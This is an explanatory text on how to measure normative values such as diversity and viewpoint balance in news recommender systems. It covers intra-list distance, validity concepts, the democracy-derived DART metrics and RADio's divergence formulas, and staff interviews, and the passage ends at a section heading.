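# Metrics for normative values in recommender systems, and how to tell whether they are valid

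## Recommender systems, normative metrics and the idea of validity

A recommender system is software that selects a few items from a large collection to show a particular person, usually without a specific request from them. News sites, social media platforms, music services and online shops all use recommender systems. News needs this kind of selection because there is so much of it. *Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations* (Vrijenhoek, 2026) puts the BBC's output at about 200 items a day, which would take more than three hours to read at a minute each. The selection influences which issues and voices get public attention, so researchers have begun to score recommendations on values such as diversity, viewpoint balance and fairness, as well as on the clicks they attract. These scores are useful only if they measure the values they are named after.

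### How a supply of items becomes a ranked list

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy et al., 2022) describes a simplified design that many commercial systems share. It starts with the supply, which is all the items the system could choose from at that moment. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough filter then reduces the supply, which can be billions of items on a large platform, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A ranking model gives each candidate a relevance score, which typically combines the predicted probabilities of a click, share or reply with other signals, such as the credibility of the source. Many systems then re-rank the best candidates by comparing them with each other, for example to stop one topic from filling the whole screen. The result is the recommendation list, the ranked items that one user sees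 at one moment.

The predictions come from past behaviour. A content-based model selects articles similar to those the reader has already opened, while collaborative filtering selects articles opened by people with similar reading habits. Many recent systems combine the two.

*Informfully Recommenders* (Heitz, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source toolkit that divides the recommender pipeline into four stages: pre-processing, the model, re-ranking and evaluation. Pre-processing prepares the click records and labels the items, using software to estimate each article's topic and sentiment and to find the parties and politicians it names. The evaluation stage computes scores on the finished lists without changing them, so its metrics can count only what was labelled during pre-processing.

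### Accuracy, variety and values

Most scores in the field are accuracy metrics, which compare a model's predictions with what users did. A common one is AUC, the share of pairs of one clicked and one unclicked article from the same user in which the model scored the clicked article higher. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Heitz and colleagues measured AUCs between 0.549 and 0.564 for three neural models on EB-NeRD, a set of click records from the Danish tabloid Ekstra Bladet. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron, 2025) explains two other standard metrics, which depend on position. MRR is higher the earlier a relevant item appears, and nDCG scores the whole ranking with more weight on the top.

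A recommender's accuracy does not determine what it recommends. Vrijenhoek recounts that at Ekstra Bladet, models with similar data, targets and accuracy recommended very different content. When she trained standard models on news data from Microsoft, one favoured sport. Another almost always put an article about food or recipes in the top three, though nobody had decided that readers should get more recipes.

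Researchers describe such differences with diversity metrics, which Dattawad and colleagues divide into descriptive and normative. A descriptive metric measures variety or difference without a standard for which differences matter or how much is right. A normative metric is meant to show how far lists serve a stated value, such as balance between viewpoints. The DART metrics for news, derived from theories of democracy, are an example of the normative type. The formula alone does not always show whether a metric is descriptive or normative, because an editor can adopt a formula for variety and declare a particular level of it desirable.

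Metrics of either sort are still uncommon. Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) complain in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* that scores for diversity, novelty and fairness remain rare. They cite a review of research on recommender evaluation in which 32% of papers used only one metric.

### Intra-list distance, and three things it leaves open

Arguably the most popular descriptive metric is intra-list distance (ILD), the average dissimilarity of all pairs of items in one list. For a list L of n items, where d(i, j) is the distance between items i and j:

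ILD(L) = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ d(i, j), summed over every pair with i < j

The fraction divides the sum by the number of pairs. The researcher chooses the distance function. The simplest one sets the distance between two items to 0 if their labels match and 1 if they differ.

Suppose a front page has three articles. Two report a government plan to raise the fuel tax, one quoting the finance minister and the other quoting the opposition. The third is a football report. If the label is the topic, the two tax articles are at distance 0 from each other and each is at distance 1 from the football report, so ILD is (0 + 1 + 1) / 3, or 0.67. If the label is the party quoted (governing, opposition, none), all three articles differ and the same page has an ILD of 1.

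The definition of ILD therefore doesn't specify which differences count, and the choice can reverse a comparison. On the Danish data, Heitz and colleagues compared a neural model called NRMS with a random-walk model, which follows chains of shared readers from article to article. The NRMS lists had higher ILD by category (0.794 against 0.743) and sentiment (0.624 against 0.439), but lower ILD by political party (0.326 against 0.392). If a recipe replaces the minister's article on the imaginary front page, ILD by topic rises to its maximum of 1, even though the only view of the tax left on the page is the opposition's. Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *A Critical Reexamination of Intra-List Distance and Dispersion*, also object on mathematical grounds that a list can reach a high ILD with near-duplicates from two opposite extremes.

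The formula also doesn't specify how much variety is enough, though people who use it tend to assume that more is better. Heitz and colleagues set a target for party mentions in lists of 20 articles: eight that name no party, and three in each of four other groups (governing parties, opposition parties, both together, and others). In a list that meets this target exactly, 150 of the 190 pairs differ, which gives an ILD of 0.789. An even split, with four articles in each of the five groups, misses the target but scores higher, because 160 pairs differ and the ILD is 0.842. The same thing happened in their tests on the Microsoft data, where a re-ranking method called MMR reached 0.842 with all three neural models. *Recommenders with a mission* (2020), the paper that introduced the DART metrics, argues that what counts as good diversity depends largely on the recommender's goal, which the ILD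 formula doesn't include.

Lastly, ILD does not account for which articles were available to recommend. Suppose the government has just presented its budget and three quarters of the day's political articles quote its ministers. A page with one article from each side then gives the opposition twice its share of the supply. On a day when the supply is even, the same page matches it, but the ILD is the same on both days. Vrijenhoek points out that the formula also omits current events and what the reader saw earlier. To account for any of this, a metric needs a reference distribution, which is a mix of topics, parties or voices to compare the list with.

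### Constructs, operationalisations and kinds of validity

Psychologists and political scientists have long measured things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or ideology. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied methods from these fields to the debate about harmful algorithms. They distinguish a construct, the abstract thing one wants to measure, from its operationalisation, the procedure that turns it into a number. Every operationalisation rests on assumptions, and Jacobs and Wallach trace many harms to treating the number as if it were the construct.

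One of their cases is software that American health care providers used to select patients for extra support. It operationalised the construct, need for care, as the predicted cost of care. Black patients had less access to care and so had generated lower costs than white patients with comparable needs, which means that even a more accurate prediction of cost would still have understated their needs. In one such system, only 18% of the selected patients were Black.

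A measurement's reliability is the degree to which its score stays stable when nothing relevant has changed. As an example of poor reliability, Jacobs and Wallach cite a statistical model that rated a respected New York teacher with 26 years' experience 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of its construct. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree and that no single test establishes it.

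Suppose a news site wants to measure viewpoint balance on its front page. Its software counts mentions of governing and opposition parties, and the score is 1 minus the gap between their shares of the total. With six mentions of governing parties and four of opposition parties, the score is 1 − (0.6 − 0.4), or 0.8.

| Property | Question | Viewpoint balance on the front page |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Is the score stable when nothing relevant has changed? | The same page should score 0.8 today and 0.8 again next week. |
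| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible? | An editor who reads a page that scored 0.9 should find both camps on it. |
| Content validity | Does the procedure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | A count of party names leaves out the unions, scientists and residents who also have views on the tax. |
| Convergent validity | Do the scores agree with other sound measures of the same construct? | Pages with high scores should be the ones that trained readers rate as balanced. |
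| Discriminant validity | Do the scores stay apart from measures of other constructs? | The score should not simply rise with the number of political articles on the page. |
| Predictive validity | Do the scores predict related things that the procedure leaves out? | Regular readers of high-scoring pages should be able to state more of the arguments on each side. |
| Consequential validity | What follows when people use the scores? | Editors who have to reach 0.9 should not start dropping party names into articles that ignore the parties' views. |

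Jacobs and Wallach list a seventh kind of validity, hypothesis validity, which requires the scores to support what people already have good reason to believe, for example that a party's own newspaper is less balanced than a public broadcaster. They concede that the distinction between this and predictive validity is unclear. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) has since applied the list to language models that grade the output of other models.

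Content validity takes the most work to establish, and Jacobs and Wallach break it into three parts. One has to state which understanding of the construct one is using, then check whether the procedure uses the right observable properties and whether it combines them in the right way. The front-page score is weak on all three. "Balance" could mean several things, a party's name is a poor proxy for its view, and the formula gives a name in the headline the same weight as one in the last paragraph. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of a news recommender, makes a similar point about proxies, stating that variety of categories or publishers is not variety of ideology.

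Evidence of convergent validity can mislead when the measures that agree share a flaw. COMPAS, a program US courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, treats arrests as a proxy for crimes. Jacobs and Wallach observe that its scores would probably agree with those of other programs that do the same, and the agreement would hide their shared weakness. Similarly, agreement between two viewpoint metrics that both count party names would be poor evidence that either is valid.

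### Why validation is harder here than for click prediction

A researcher can test a click predictor by hiding some of the clicks in a log and checking the model's predictions against them. Said and colleagues object that such tests give a model a higher score for finding what the user found anyway, but not for finding a better article that the user never saw. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* likewise treats clicks as an incomplete proxy for attention. Still, two teams with the same log will agree on whether somebody clicked, whereas no log records whether a front page was balanced.

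*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) describes a similar gap at Twitter, where the researchers wanted to measure how much users valued the notifications they received. People click and reply for many reasons, including anger, so the researchers expected their measure to differ from engagement figures and did not judge it by them. Instead, they assumed that a user who pressed "See less often" did not value the notification, and used a statistical model to infer from this what other behaviours implied about value.

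The researchers then checked whether the results matched expectations. A click should have raised the probability that a user valued a notification from its starting value of 0.5, but one version of the model lowered it to 0.316. The researchers realised that people often open a notification to see what it is before they press "See less often". Once the model allowed for this, a click raised the probability to 0.652. The check exposed an error, but the researchers also used the expectation to guide the repair, so the final agreement is weaker support than an independent test would be. Viewpoint balance lacks even this kind of anchor, since a reader who sees only the finished page has little way of knowing what the system left out.

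The other obstacle is disagreement about the value itself. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness an "essentially contested" construct, meaning that people understand it in different ways that can conflict. Their main example is again COMPAS. Journalists showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. The company replied that a high-risk rating meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Both statements can be true, and mathematicians have proved that when the two groups reoffend at different rates, no such system can satisfy both standards. Jacobs and Wallach read the dispute as a disagreement about values, expressed in mathematics that makes it harder for the people affected to take part.

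Vrijenhoek and her co-authors suggest that diversity is contested in the same sense. One editor may want the front page to give equal space to government and opposition, another may want space in proportion to seats in parliament, and a third may want extra room for groups that seldom get a hearing. A page that mentions the government six times and the opposition four times fails the first editor's standard but meets the second's exactly if the government holds 60% of the seats. Collecting more data would not settle which editor is right. It also matters whose goals count. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025), which describes metrics as "measurable proxies towards goals", notes that readers may care about discovering new items, providers about revenue, and regulators about fairness and representation.

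Jacobs and Wallach conclude that whoever proposes a metric should say which understanding of the value it operationalises, so that others can test it against that understanding. This makes validation possible, but it also means that a metric can be valid for one newsroom's idea of balance and invalid for another's.

### Which evidence bears on which kind of validity

Different research methods address different rows of the table above. Theoretical arguments bear on content validity because they spell out what the value means and therefore what a metric has to include. Interviews and workshops with people who run recommenders also bear on content validity, and they bear on face validity when editors look at actual scores and say whether they recognise their own product in them. Mathematical analysis can show whether a score changes in the right direction when a list changes, which is part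 of content validity. It can also show whether the score changes for irrelevant reasons, such as the length of the list, which is a matter of reliability and discriminant validity.

Checks on labels first test reliability, because if software identifies a different party each time it processes the same article, any metric that counts those labels is unreliable. They also test content validity, since a stable label can still record the wrong thing. Comparing several metrics on recorded data provides convergent and discriminant evidence, subject to the COMPAS trap. Studies that compare a metric with people's perceptions, as researchers have done with ILD, also provide convergent evidence, provided readers can notice the construct.

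Testing predictive validity requires experiments in which some people receive higher-scoring lists than others, and researchers then measure what participants know, think or do. Assessing consequential validity depends mostly on observing recommenders in use. Stray and colleagues recall Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to change its meaning once important decisions depend on it, as when teachers begin to teach to the test. A score that works well in evaluation may stop working when a company sets it as the re-ranker's target.

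## Metrics derived from theories of democracy

The DART metrics start from a recommender's purpose, which intra-list distance leaves out. *Recommenders with a mission* takes the purpose of news recommendation from democratic theory, where scholars have long disagreed about what citizens need to know and what the media owe them, and derives the five metrics from their answers. Each metric therefore has a stated reason, and a critic can compare the metric with that reason.

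### Four models of democracy

The theory behind these metrics comes from Natali Helberger of the Institute for Information Law in Amsterdam. *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (Helberger, 2019) starts from two jobs that the media have in a democracy, which are to inform citizens and to provide a forum where people meet ideas other than their own. Personalisation can make people better informed and still shrink the forum, because readers who each get the news they need may have little of it in common. How bad that is depends on one's theory of democracy. Helberger develops three theories and sketches a fourth.

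In liberal theories of democracy, citizens need to do little beyond voting, and what they read between elections is their own business. A liberal recommender therefore follows the reader's interests, even if these are cat videos and celebrity gossip. News media still have to warn everyone about a crisis and explain the parties' plans before an election, but they can do that on the ordinary website, without the recommender. The system may not deliberately exclude an opinion, but it doesn't have to make sure that any opinion is seen. Helberger even considers filter bubbles useful here, since readers who follow one subject closely can become the experts on whom a liberal democracy relies. The liberal concerns are manipulation by advertisers or parties, privacy, and readers who cannot change the settings.

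In participatory theories, citizens govern together and need to follow politics. Editors use the recommender to show people what they ought to know. It should represent the main political viewpoints in proportion to their presence in society, and adapt the form of the news to people with different knowledge and tastes. If someone reads mostly about celebrities, the system may nudge her towards politics. Because the editors make the choices, Helberger wants them to explain their logic to the community.

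Deliberative theories assume that people form their opinions by comparing them with opposing ones. Viewpoints should get equal space, however many people hold them, and the tone should be rational and impartial. Personalisation can help, because a system with data on a reader's beliefs can look for arguments she has not yet considered. It could also show her where she stands on the political spectrum. But the same data can also be used to shield her from disagreement, which is why Helberger sees the greatest opportunities and the most profound threats in this tradition.

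Critical theorists object that calm debate suits people who already have power. A critical recommender gives prominence to marginalised voices and allows emotional and provocative writing. Helberger thinks such a system is unlikely under normal market conditions, but suggests that campaign groups or public broadcasters might want one.

Helberger concludes that there is no gold standard for a democratic recommender. A recommender that follows readers' interests does well by liberal standards and very poorly by participatory ones. *Recommenders with a mission* therefore leaves the choice of a model of democracy to each media company.

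### The five DART metrics

Calibration measures how closely a list of recommendations matches the reader's preferences, as estimated from her reading history. One version compares topics and another compares complexity, since the same person may want complex articles about politics and simple ones about medicine.

Fragmentation measures how little the lists of different readers overlap. It compares news stories, not articles, so two people who get different reports on the same budget still share a story. This follows from the participatory idea that citizens should know about the same events but need not read the same texts. The original formula was 1 minus rank-biased overlap, which compares the top item of two lists, then the top two, the top three and so on, giving more weight to the early comparisons.

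Activation measures the strength of emotion in the articles. It rests on research that links feelings such as anger and hope to collective action. Software rates each text from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive), and the metric uses the absolute value because joy can move people as well as outrage can. In the original version, the score was half the difference between the list's average and the supply's, so a positive score meant the list was more emotional than the supply.

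Representation measures the mix of opinions in the list, or what people say. Alternative Voices measures who says it, and specifically how often the list mentions people from minority or otherwise marginalised groups. The original formula for Alternative Voices compared two rates:

Alternative Voices = (q⁺ / p⁺) / (q⁻ / p⁻)

Here q⁺ and p⁺ count mentions of people from these groups in the list and in the supply, and q⁻ and p⁻ count mentions of everyone else. If the supply contains 20 mentions of people from marginalised groups and 80 of others, and the list contains 3 and 7, the score is (3/20) / (7/80), or 1.71. A score of 1 would mean the recommender selected mentions of both groups at the same rate.

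These formulas produced scores on different scales. Calibration could rise to infinity and Activation could fall below zero, and only Fragmentation took account of the order of the list. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, feared that editors would not adopt scores that were so hard to explain, and rewrote all five as divergences between 0 and 1. An expanded journal version by Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024), also titled *RADio*, adds proofs and a longer discussion of design choices. In both papers, 0 means that a list has the same mix as its reference distribution, and a higher score means a bigger difference. The papers give these expectations for each model:

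| Metric | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration for topics | Low | High | – | – |
| Calibration for complexity | Low | Low | – | – |
| Fragmentation | High | Low | Low | – |
| Activation | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Representation | – | Reflective | Equal | Inverse |
| Alternative Voices | – | Medium | – | High |

Every system in the RADio tests on Microsoft's news data scored close to 0.9 on Fragmentation, which means that readers hardly share any stories. A newsroom that follows the liberal model of democracy can take such a score as a sign that its readers are pursuing their own interests, but one that follows the participatory or deliberative model has to treat it as a failure. A topic Calibration of 0.1, which means that recommendations closely match readers' habitual topics, is also a success under the liberal model. A participatory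 newsroom would aim to lead readers away from those topics while still matching the difficulty of the articles to their abilities.

The entries for Representation are reference distributions, not levels. "Reflective" means that each viewpoint should have the same share of the list as it has of the supply, "equal" means that all viewpoints should have the same share of the list, and "inverse" means that the viewpoints rarest in the supply should have the largest shares of the list.

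### How RADio computes a score

RADio begins with the list distribution Q, the share of the list that belongs to each category, such as each party. People are less likely to see items further down, so the item at rank r gets the weight 1/r. The share of a category x is the weight of its items divided by the weight of all items:

Q(x) = Σ (1/r), summed over the items in x / Σ (1/r), summed over the whole list

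The reference distribution P gives the shares with which to compare Q. It differs between the metrics:

| Metric | Q: shares in the reader's list of | P: the same shares in |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | topics, or levels of complexity | her reading history, with more weight on recent articles |
| Fragmentation | news stories | another reader's list, also with rank weights |
| Activation | levels of emotional strength | the supply |
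| Representation | viewpoints, for example parties | the supply |
| Alternative Voices | people from marginalised groups and others | the supply |

For Fragmentation, RADio averages the scores of randomly chosen pairs of readers, because a large site has too many pairs to compare them all.

A standard way to compare two distributions is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) × log₂(P(x) / Q(x)), summed over all categories

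Each term compares a category's share in P with its share in Q, and the factor P(x) gives more weight to categories that are large in the reference. If P and Q are identical, every ratio is 1, so every logarithm and the sum are 0. KL divergence has two drawbacks for this purpose. Swapping P and Q changes its value, although a comparison between two readers should give the same result in either order. It also has no upper limit, because a category that is present in P but absent from Q leads to a division by zero.

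Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids both problems with a detour through the average of the two distributions, M(x) = (P(x) + Q(x)) / 2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

The score is the same whether P is compared with Q or Q with P. A category is absent from M only if it is absent from both P and Q, so the divisions by zero disappear. With base-2 logarithms, the score cannot exceed 1.

RADio then takes the square root of the JS divergence. Unlike JS itself, the root obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two distributions is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. The RADio papers call the root "JS divergence", so anyone comparing their scores with other published figures has to check whether those figures also use the root.

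The papers also mix a little of each distribution into the other before they compute anything. With α as a small number close to zero, the smoothed versions are:

Q̃(x) = (1 − α) Q(x) + α P(x)

P̃(x) = (1 − α) P(x) + α Q(x)

Every category that occurs in either distribution then has a nonzero share in both. KL divergence needs this step. Suppose the supply is split evenly between two parties and every article in the list mentions the same one. KL(P, Q) is then infinite without smoothing, about 4.5 with an α of 0.001 and about 2.8 with an α of 0.01, so the score depends largely on an arbitrary choice of α. The square root of JS divergence barely changes in the same example, from 0.558 without smoothing to 0.555 with an α of 0.001.

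Both divergences are f-divergences, which have the form Σ Q(x) f(P(x) / Q(x)) with a different function f for each divergence. RADio uses this general form so that a developer can replace one divergence with another without changing the rest of the calculation.

### A worked example

Suppose a list has three articles, which mention party A, party B and party A in that order, and the supply is split evenly between the parties. The rank weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, which add up to 11/6. Party A has ranks 1 and 3, whose weights add up to 4/3, or 8/11 of the total. Party B has the other 3/11.

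| Distribution | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| List, Q | 0.727 | 0.273 |
| Supply, P | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Average, M | 0.614 | 0.386 |

The two halves of the JS formula are:

KL(P, M) = 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.614) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.386) ≈ 0.038

KL(Q, M) = 0.727 × log₂(0.727 / 0.614) + 0.273 × log₂(0.273 / 0.386) ≈ 0.041

Their average, the JS divergence, is about 0.040, and its square root, the Representation score, is about 0.20. Using KL divergence instead would give 0.167 from P to Q and 0.155 from Q to P.

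If the article about party B moves to the top, the order becomes B, A, A. Party B now has 6/11 of the weight and party A has 5/11, and the score falls to about 0.04. With B at the bottom, the score rises to 0.29. Without rank weights, the score would be 0.14 for all three orders. An editor can therefore move the list most of the way to its target just by reordering the articles.

The reference distribution matters just as much. On the budget day from the previous section, three quarters of the political articles in the supply quoted the government. If party A is the government, the original list A, B, A gets three quite different scores:

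| Reference distribution | Share of A | Share of B | Score of the list A, B, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective (participatory model) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Equal (deliberative model) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Inverse (critical model) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.41 |

The participatory newsroom has practically reached its goal, and the critical newsroom is a long way from its own.

In this table a low score is good under every model, because the reference reflects what that model requires. *Recommenders with a mission* defined Representation this way. Both RADio papers instead write the formula with the supply as P, and in their example of a critical section of a website, with the imagined title "A different perspective", the goal is a high divergence from the supply. This is risky because divergence doesn't show which way a page differs from the supply. Against the budget-day supply, a page on which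 all three articles mention the government scores 0.37, while an even split between the parties would score only 0.22. An editor who sought a high score to favour the opposition would therefore prefer the page that leaves it out, a mistake that the inverse reference avoids.

### Four design questions

Vrijenhoek and colleagues reduce the design of such a metric to three questions: which feature of the articles matters, which distribution to compare it with, and whether the divergence should be low, high or something else. Their optional rank discount adds a fourth question, which is whether articles lower in the ranking should count less.

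The feature can be topic, party, tone or anything else that can be labelled, and the level of detail affects the score. In their tests, average Calibration rose from about 0.6 to about 0.8 when subcategories such as American football replaced broad categories such as sport. Neither figure is more correct, so a newsroom has to decide whether a baseball report counts as something a football fan likes.

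Choosing the reference also means deciding how many lists to judge together. The preprint of *Recommenders with a mission* notes that a single list need not cover the full range of opinion as long as all the recommendations together do. If a recommender offers a reader only party A on Monday and only party B on Tuesday, each list scores 0.56 against an even reference, but the two lists together score 0. The reader gets that balance only if she visits on both days.

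The table of models gives expected values only in words, such as "medium", and Vrijenhoek and colleagues state that they do not intend RADio to supply thresholds for diverse recommendations. A newsroom can use the scores to tell which of two systems is closer to its model, but not whether either is close enough.

The rank discount reflects an assumption about how quickly readers' attention falls as they move down the list. The first of ten articles gets 34% of the total weight under a discount of 1/r, compared with 22% under the gentler discount of nDCG, one of the accuracy metrics from the previous section. Vrijenhoek and colleagues prefer the steeper discount because people look at only a small part of a news site, whereas someone with a specific search query is more inclined to scroll. They add that position on a news page does not always reflect relevance, since editors may have designed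 the layout. If the system ranks every article in the supply, the evaluator needs either a discount or a cutoff. Without one, the list and the supply contain the same articles, so Activation, Representation and Alternative Voices are all 0 whatever the order.

### How far the derivation supports validity

The derivation helps most with the first part of content validity, a clear statement of the construct. The DART metrics have far more clearly stated constructs than ILD. The theory also leads to properties that a general idea of variety would miss. For example, Calibration for complexity comes from the participatory demand that news be accessible to people with different abilities, and asking how different two articles are would not lead to it.

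However, much of what Helberger asks of a liberal recommender, such as privacy, user control and independence from advertisers, cannot be measured from recommendation lists. The metrics also miss something more central to the deliberative model. Helberger argues that a truly diverse recommendation in this tradition challenges a particular person's beliefs, but Representation compares everyone's list with the same equal split. A page therefore gets the same score whether a socialist or a conservative receives it, although different articles on it are new to each. The RADio formula could capture this difference by comparing the viewpoints in a list with those in the reader's history, and Vrijenhoek and colleagues propose this for newsrooms that want to offer new perspectives. None of the five DART metrics makes this comparison. The preprint of *Recommenders with a mission* notes that the metrics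 also omit the debate and protest that recommendations provoke, which one can observe only after people have read them.

A low Activation score means something different in RADio than it did under the original formula. Under the original formula, it meant that the list was calm, which matches the rational tone required by the deliberative model. In RADio, it means that the list resembles the supply of available articles. If most of those articles are angry in tone, an equally angry list scores 0 and appears to satisfy the deliberative model, while a calm list is penalised with a higher score.

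The theory also does not settle the target values in the table of models. For Alternative Voices, the deliberative model has a dash in the preprint of *Recommenders with a mission*, "medium" in the published version and a dash again in RADio. The published version says in its text that the critical model calls for low Fragmentation, but leaves that cell of its table empty. Vrijenhoek and colleagues list medium Activation for the participatory model, but say when discussing their results that the model prescribes low Activation. Some of these inconsistencies may be mistakes. But the theory itself is imprecise about Activation, since Helberger wants a participatory recommender to sound galvanising when it aims to mobilise people and conciliatory when it aims to foster tolerance, and "medium" is a compromise between the two. If overlapping teams of authors can derive different target values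 from the same theory, a newsroom should not treat any one set as the set the theory requires.

A larger limit is that the derivation shows what to measure if one accepts a given model, but gives no reason to accept that model. Vrijenhoek expects a commercial publisher to choose differently from a public broadcaster, and an organisation in the Netherlands differently from one in Brazil. The list of models is also open-ended, since Helberger selected the theories that media scholars use most. Agonistic theories, for example, which treat political conflict as permanent and try to make it productive, could add another column to the table.

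Vrijenhoek and colleagues observe that most current recommenders are in line with the liberal model "inadvertently", because they follow users' preferences. A company that is free to choose its model could therefore look at its scores first, pick the liberal model, and present an ordinary click-driven system as a democratic achievement. The scores test a recommender against a model only if the newsroom has committed to that model beforehand.

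Even a sound derivation does not show that the software counts the right thing. In the worked example, the score of 0.20 is based on mentions of parties. It would be the same if the third article reported a corruption inquiry into party A and quoted only that party's opponents. It would also be the same if both parties supported the fuel tax, although the list would then contain two party names and one viewpoint. *Recommenders with a mission* offers party names as a stopgap. The metric needs software that finds the opinions in an article and determines whether each is for, against or neutral on a given statement, a task that the paper calls extremely complex even for humans.

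The other metrics depend on similar substitutions. Alternative Voices counts a member of a minority whom the article only mentions, perhaps with hostility, as if that person had spoken. Activation rests on the assumption that emotional writing moves readers to act, although anger makes some people act and others withdraw. These substitutions would remain even if software assigned every label correctly. The paper warns of the "formalism trap", the mistake of thinking that mathematics can settle the meaning of a contested social concept. It lists validity tests similar to those of Jacobs and Wallach as future work.

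### When the supply itself is skewed

Three of the five metrics use the supply as their reference, so they cannot detect faults in the supply. If nine out of ten political articles on a site are about party A, a recommender that recommends articles in the same proportions gets a perfect reflective score. The equal reference would reveal the imbalance between the parties the evaluator has listed, but not the absence of a party left off the list because the newsroom never covers it.

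Vrijenhoek and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics are limited to the data, and suggest taking the reference from outside it. A newsroom could compare its recommendation lists with the output of competitors or state-funded media, or with official statistics such as the distribution of parties in government. Seats in parliament are an obvious choice because the figures are public and the newsroom cannot alter them.

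An external reference also separates the recommender's contribution to an imbalance from the newsroom's. Suppose the two parties hold equal numbers of seats in parliament and, as on the budget day, three quarters of the supply is about party A. The list A, B, A is at a distance of 0.20 from parliament and the supply is at 0.22, but the list is only 0.02 from the supply. The imbalance therefore comes almost entirely from what the newsroom published, and a better algorithm could correct it only by showing the few articles about party B more prominently.

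Using parliament as the standard, however, assumes that a party's share of seats measures how much attention its views deserve. In systems with a single winner per district, a party with a substantial minority of the votes can win almost no seats, and the metric would then limit its articles to that tiny share. The standard also stays fixed between elections, while public opinion changes. Giving parties space in proportion to their political strength is also a participatory idea. A deliberative newsroom would use parliament only to list the parties, and would give each the same space.

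A critical newsroom would have to invert the parties' seat shares, but *Recommenders with a mission* gives no formula for that. If the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, reversing their order gives the smallest party 60% of the coverage, while weighting each party by 1 divided by its share gives it 67%. Either way, the smallest party would get most of the newsroom's political coverage, whether or not it speaks for the marginalised people the critical model is concerned with.

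Parliament also contains only parties. If a union leader replaces party A in the third article of the example, the list includes another voice on the fuel tax. But unions have no seats, so their share of the reference is zero and the score worsens from 0.20 to 0.34. The evaluator could add a category for voices outside parliament, but no official statistic gives its size, so the evaluator would have to choose it.

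Unlike seat shares, competitors' output includes unions and scientists and reflects the day's events. Using it as a standard assumes that the competitors are not skewed in the same way, but media that rely on the same sources may well be. Vrijenhoek and colleagues doubt that algorithms alone can solve the problem. They suggest that the procedures many newsrooms already use to guarantee the quality of what they publish should also cover what the recommender selects.

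## Interviews and workshops with the people who run news recommenders

With the DART metrics, the newsroom chooses which model of democracy to follow. This assumes that its staff know what they want from a recommender, agree on it, and can tell from a score whether they are getting it. Several research teams have gone to media organisations to find out.

### Five diverse items out of fifteen

For *Diversity of What?*, Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues (2024) interviewed twelve people at three public service organisations in the Netherlands: six at a broadcaster, four at a library and two at a news organisation. Some were developers, and others worked in business, curation or product management. The researchers chose public bodies because they expected them to agree more with one another than with, say, a commercial music service.

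In the main exercise, each interviewee acted as the recommender. The researchers laid out 15 items from the organisation's own catalogue and asked for a diverse selection of five, without defining diversity or describing the user. They asked interviewees to think aloud, because they cared more about the reasons than the final selection. They then coded the transcripts for aspects (the properties people considered) and tactics (the ways people used those properties to make a list diverse).

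The coding table, which Vrijenhoek reprints in her 2026 thesis, lists 34 aspects. Eighteen belong to the item, such as topic, complexity and popularity. Fourteen belong to people, who may be an item's makers, its subjects or its users, and include age, religion and viewpoint. The other two, current events and society, belong to the outside world. The tactics were fewer, but they differed more sharply:

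| Tactic | Example from the interviews | Interviewees who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the items in the list | Balance entertainment and information | 11 |
| Match the user | Help readers recognise themselves in an author or main character | 10 |
| Depart from the user's habits | Show people something outside their "bubble" | 6 |
| Choose items that are varied in themselves | A political programme with guests from many of the major parties | 5 |
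| Reflect or counter the outside world | Show parties in proportion to their size in government, or favour subjects that seldom get attention | 4 |

Some of these tactics conflict. The broadcaster wants viewers to recognise themselves in its programmes and also to meet people unlike themselves, so the same list can be too far from a viewer's habits for the first aim and too close to them for the second. Intra-list distance captures only the most popular tactic and can penalise another. For example, if items are labelled by the set of parties represented, a list of five debates that each include guests from every major party scores 0 because all five labels match, even though each debate is diverse on its own.

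The table also allows a rough check of the DART metrics. Calibration covers topic, which all twelve people mentioned, and Representation covers viewpoint, which ten mentioned. Activation depends on sentiment, which only one person mentioned, and Fragmentation compares different users' lists, which none of the tactics does. These counts are weak evidence of what matters to staff, because the researchers had chosen the 15 items and someone putting together a single list has little reason to think about other people's lists. Vrijenhoek and colleagues decline to rank the aspects for similar reasons.

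People disagreed even within one organisation. Some library staff were content for readers to stick to comics and manga, while others wanted to push them towards more literary books. Interviewees also disagreed about whether popularity should count for or against an item. Sometimes people wanted less variety. One librarian, for example, preferred to offer only books that fit the time a reader was willing to spend. The news organisation saw diversity mostly as a matter for its journalists, who it thought should include several perspectives in a story before any software selects it.

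Vrijenhoek and colleagues conclude that the field is unlikely ever to agree on a standard definition of diversity, and that each organisation should instead state what it means by the term. Their twelve participants, eleven of them white and nine of them men, were enough to show that even similar employers had no shared definition, but too few and too alike to show how common each view is or to provide a complete list of the aspects of diversity.

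### From a wish to a line of code

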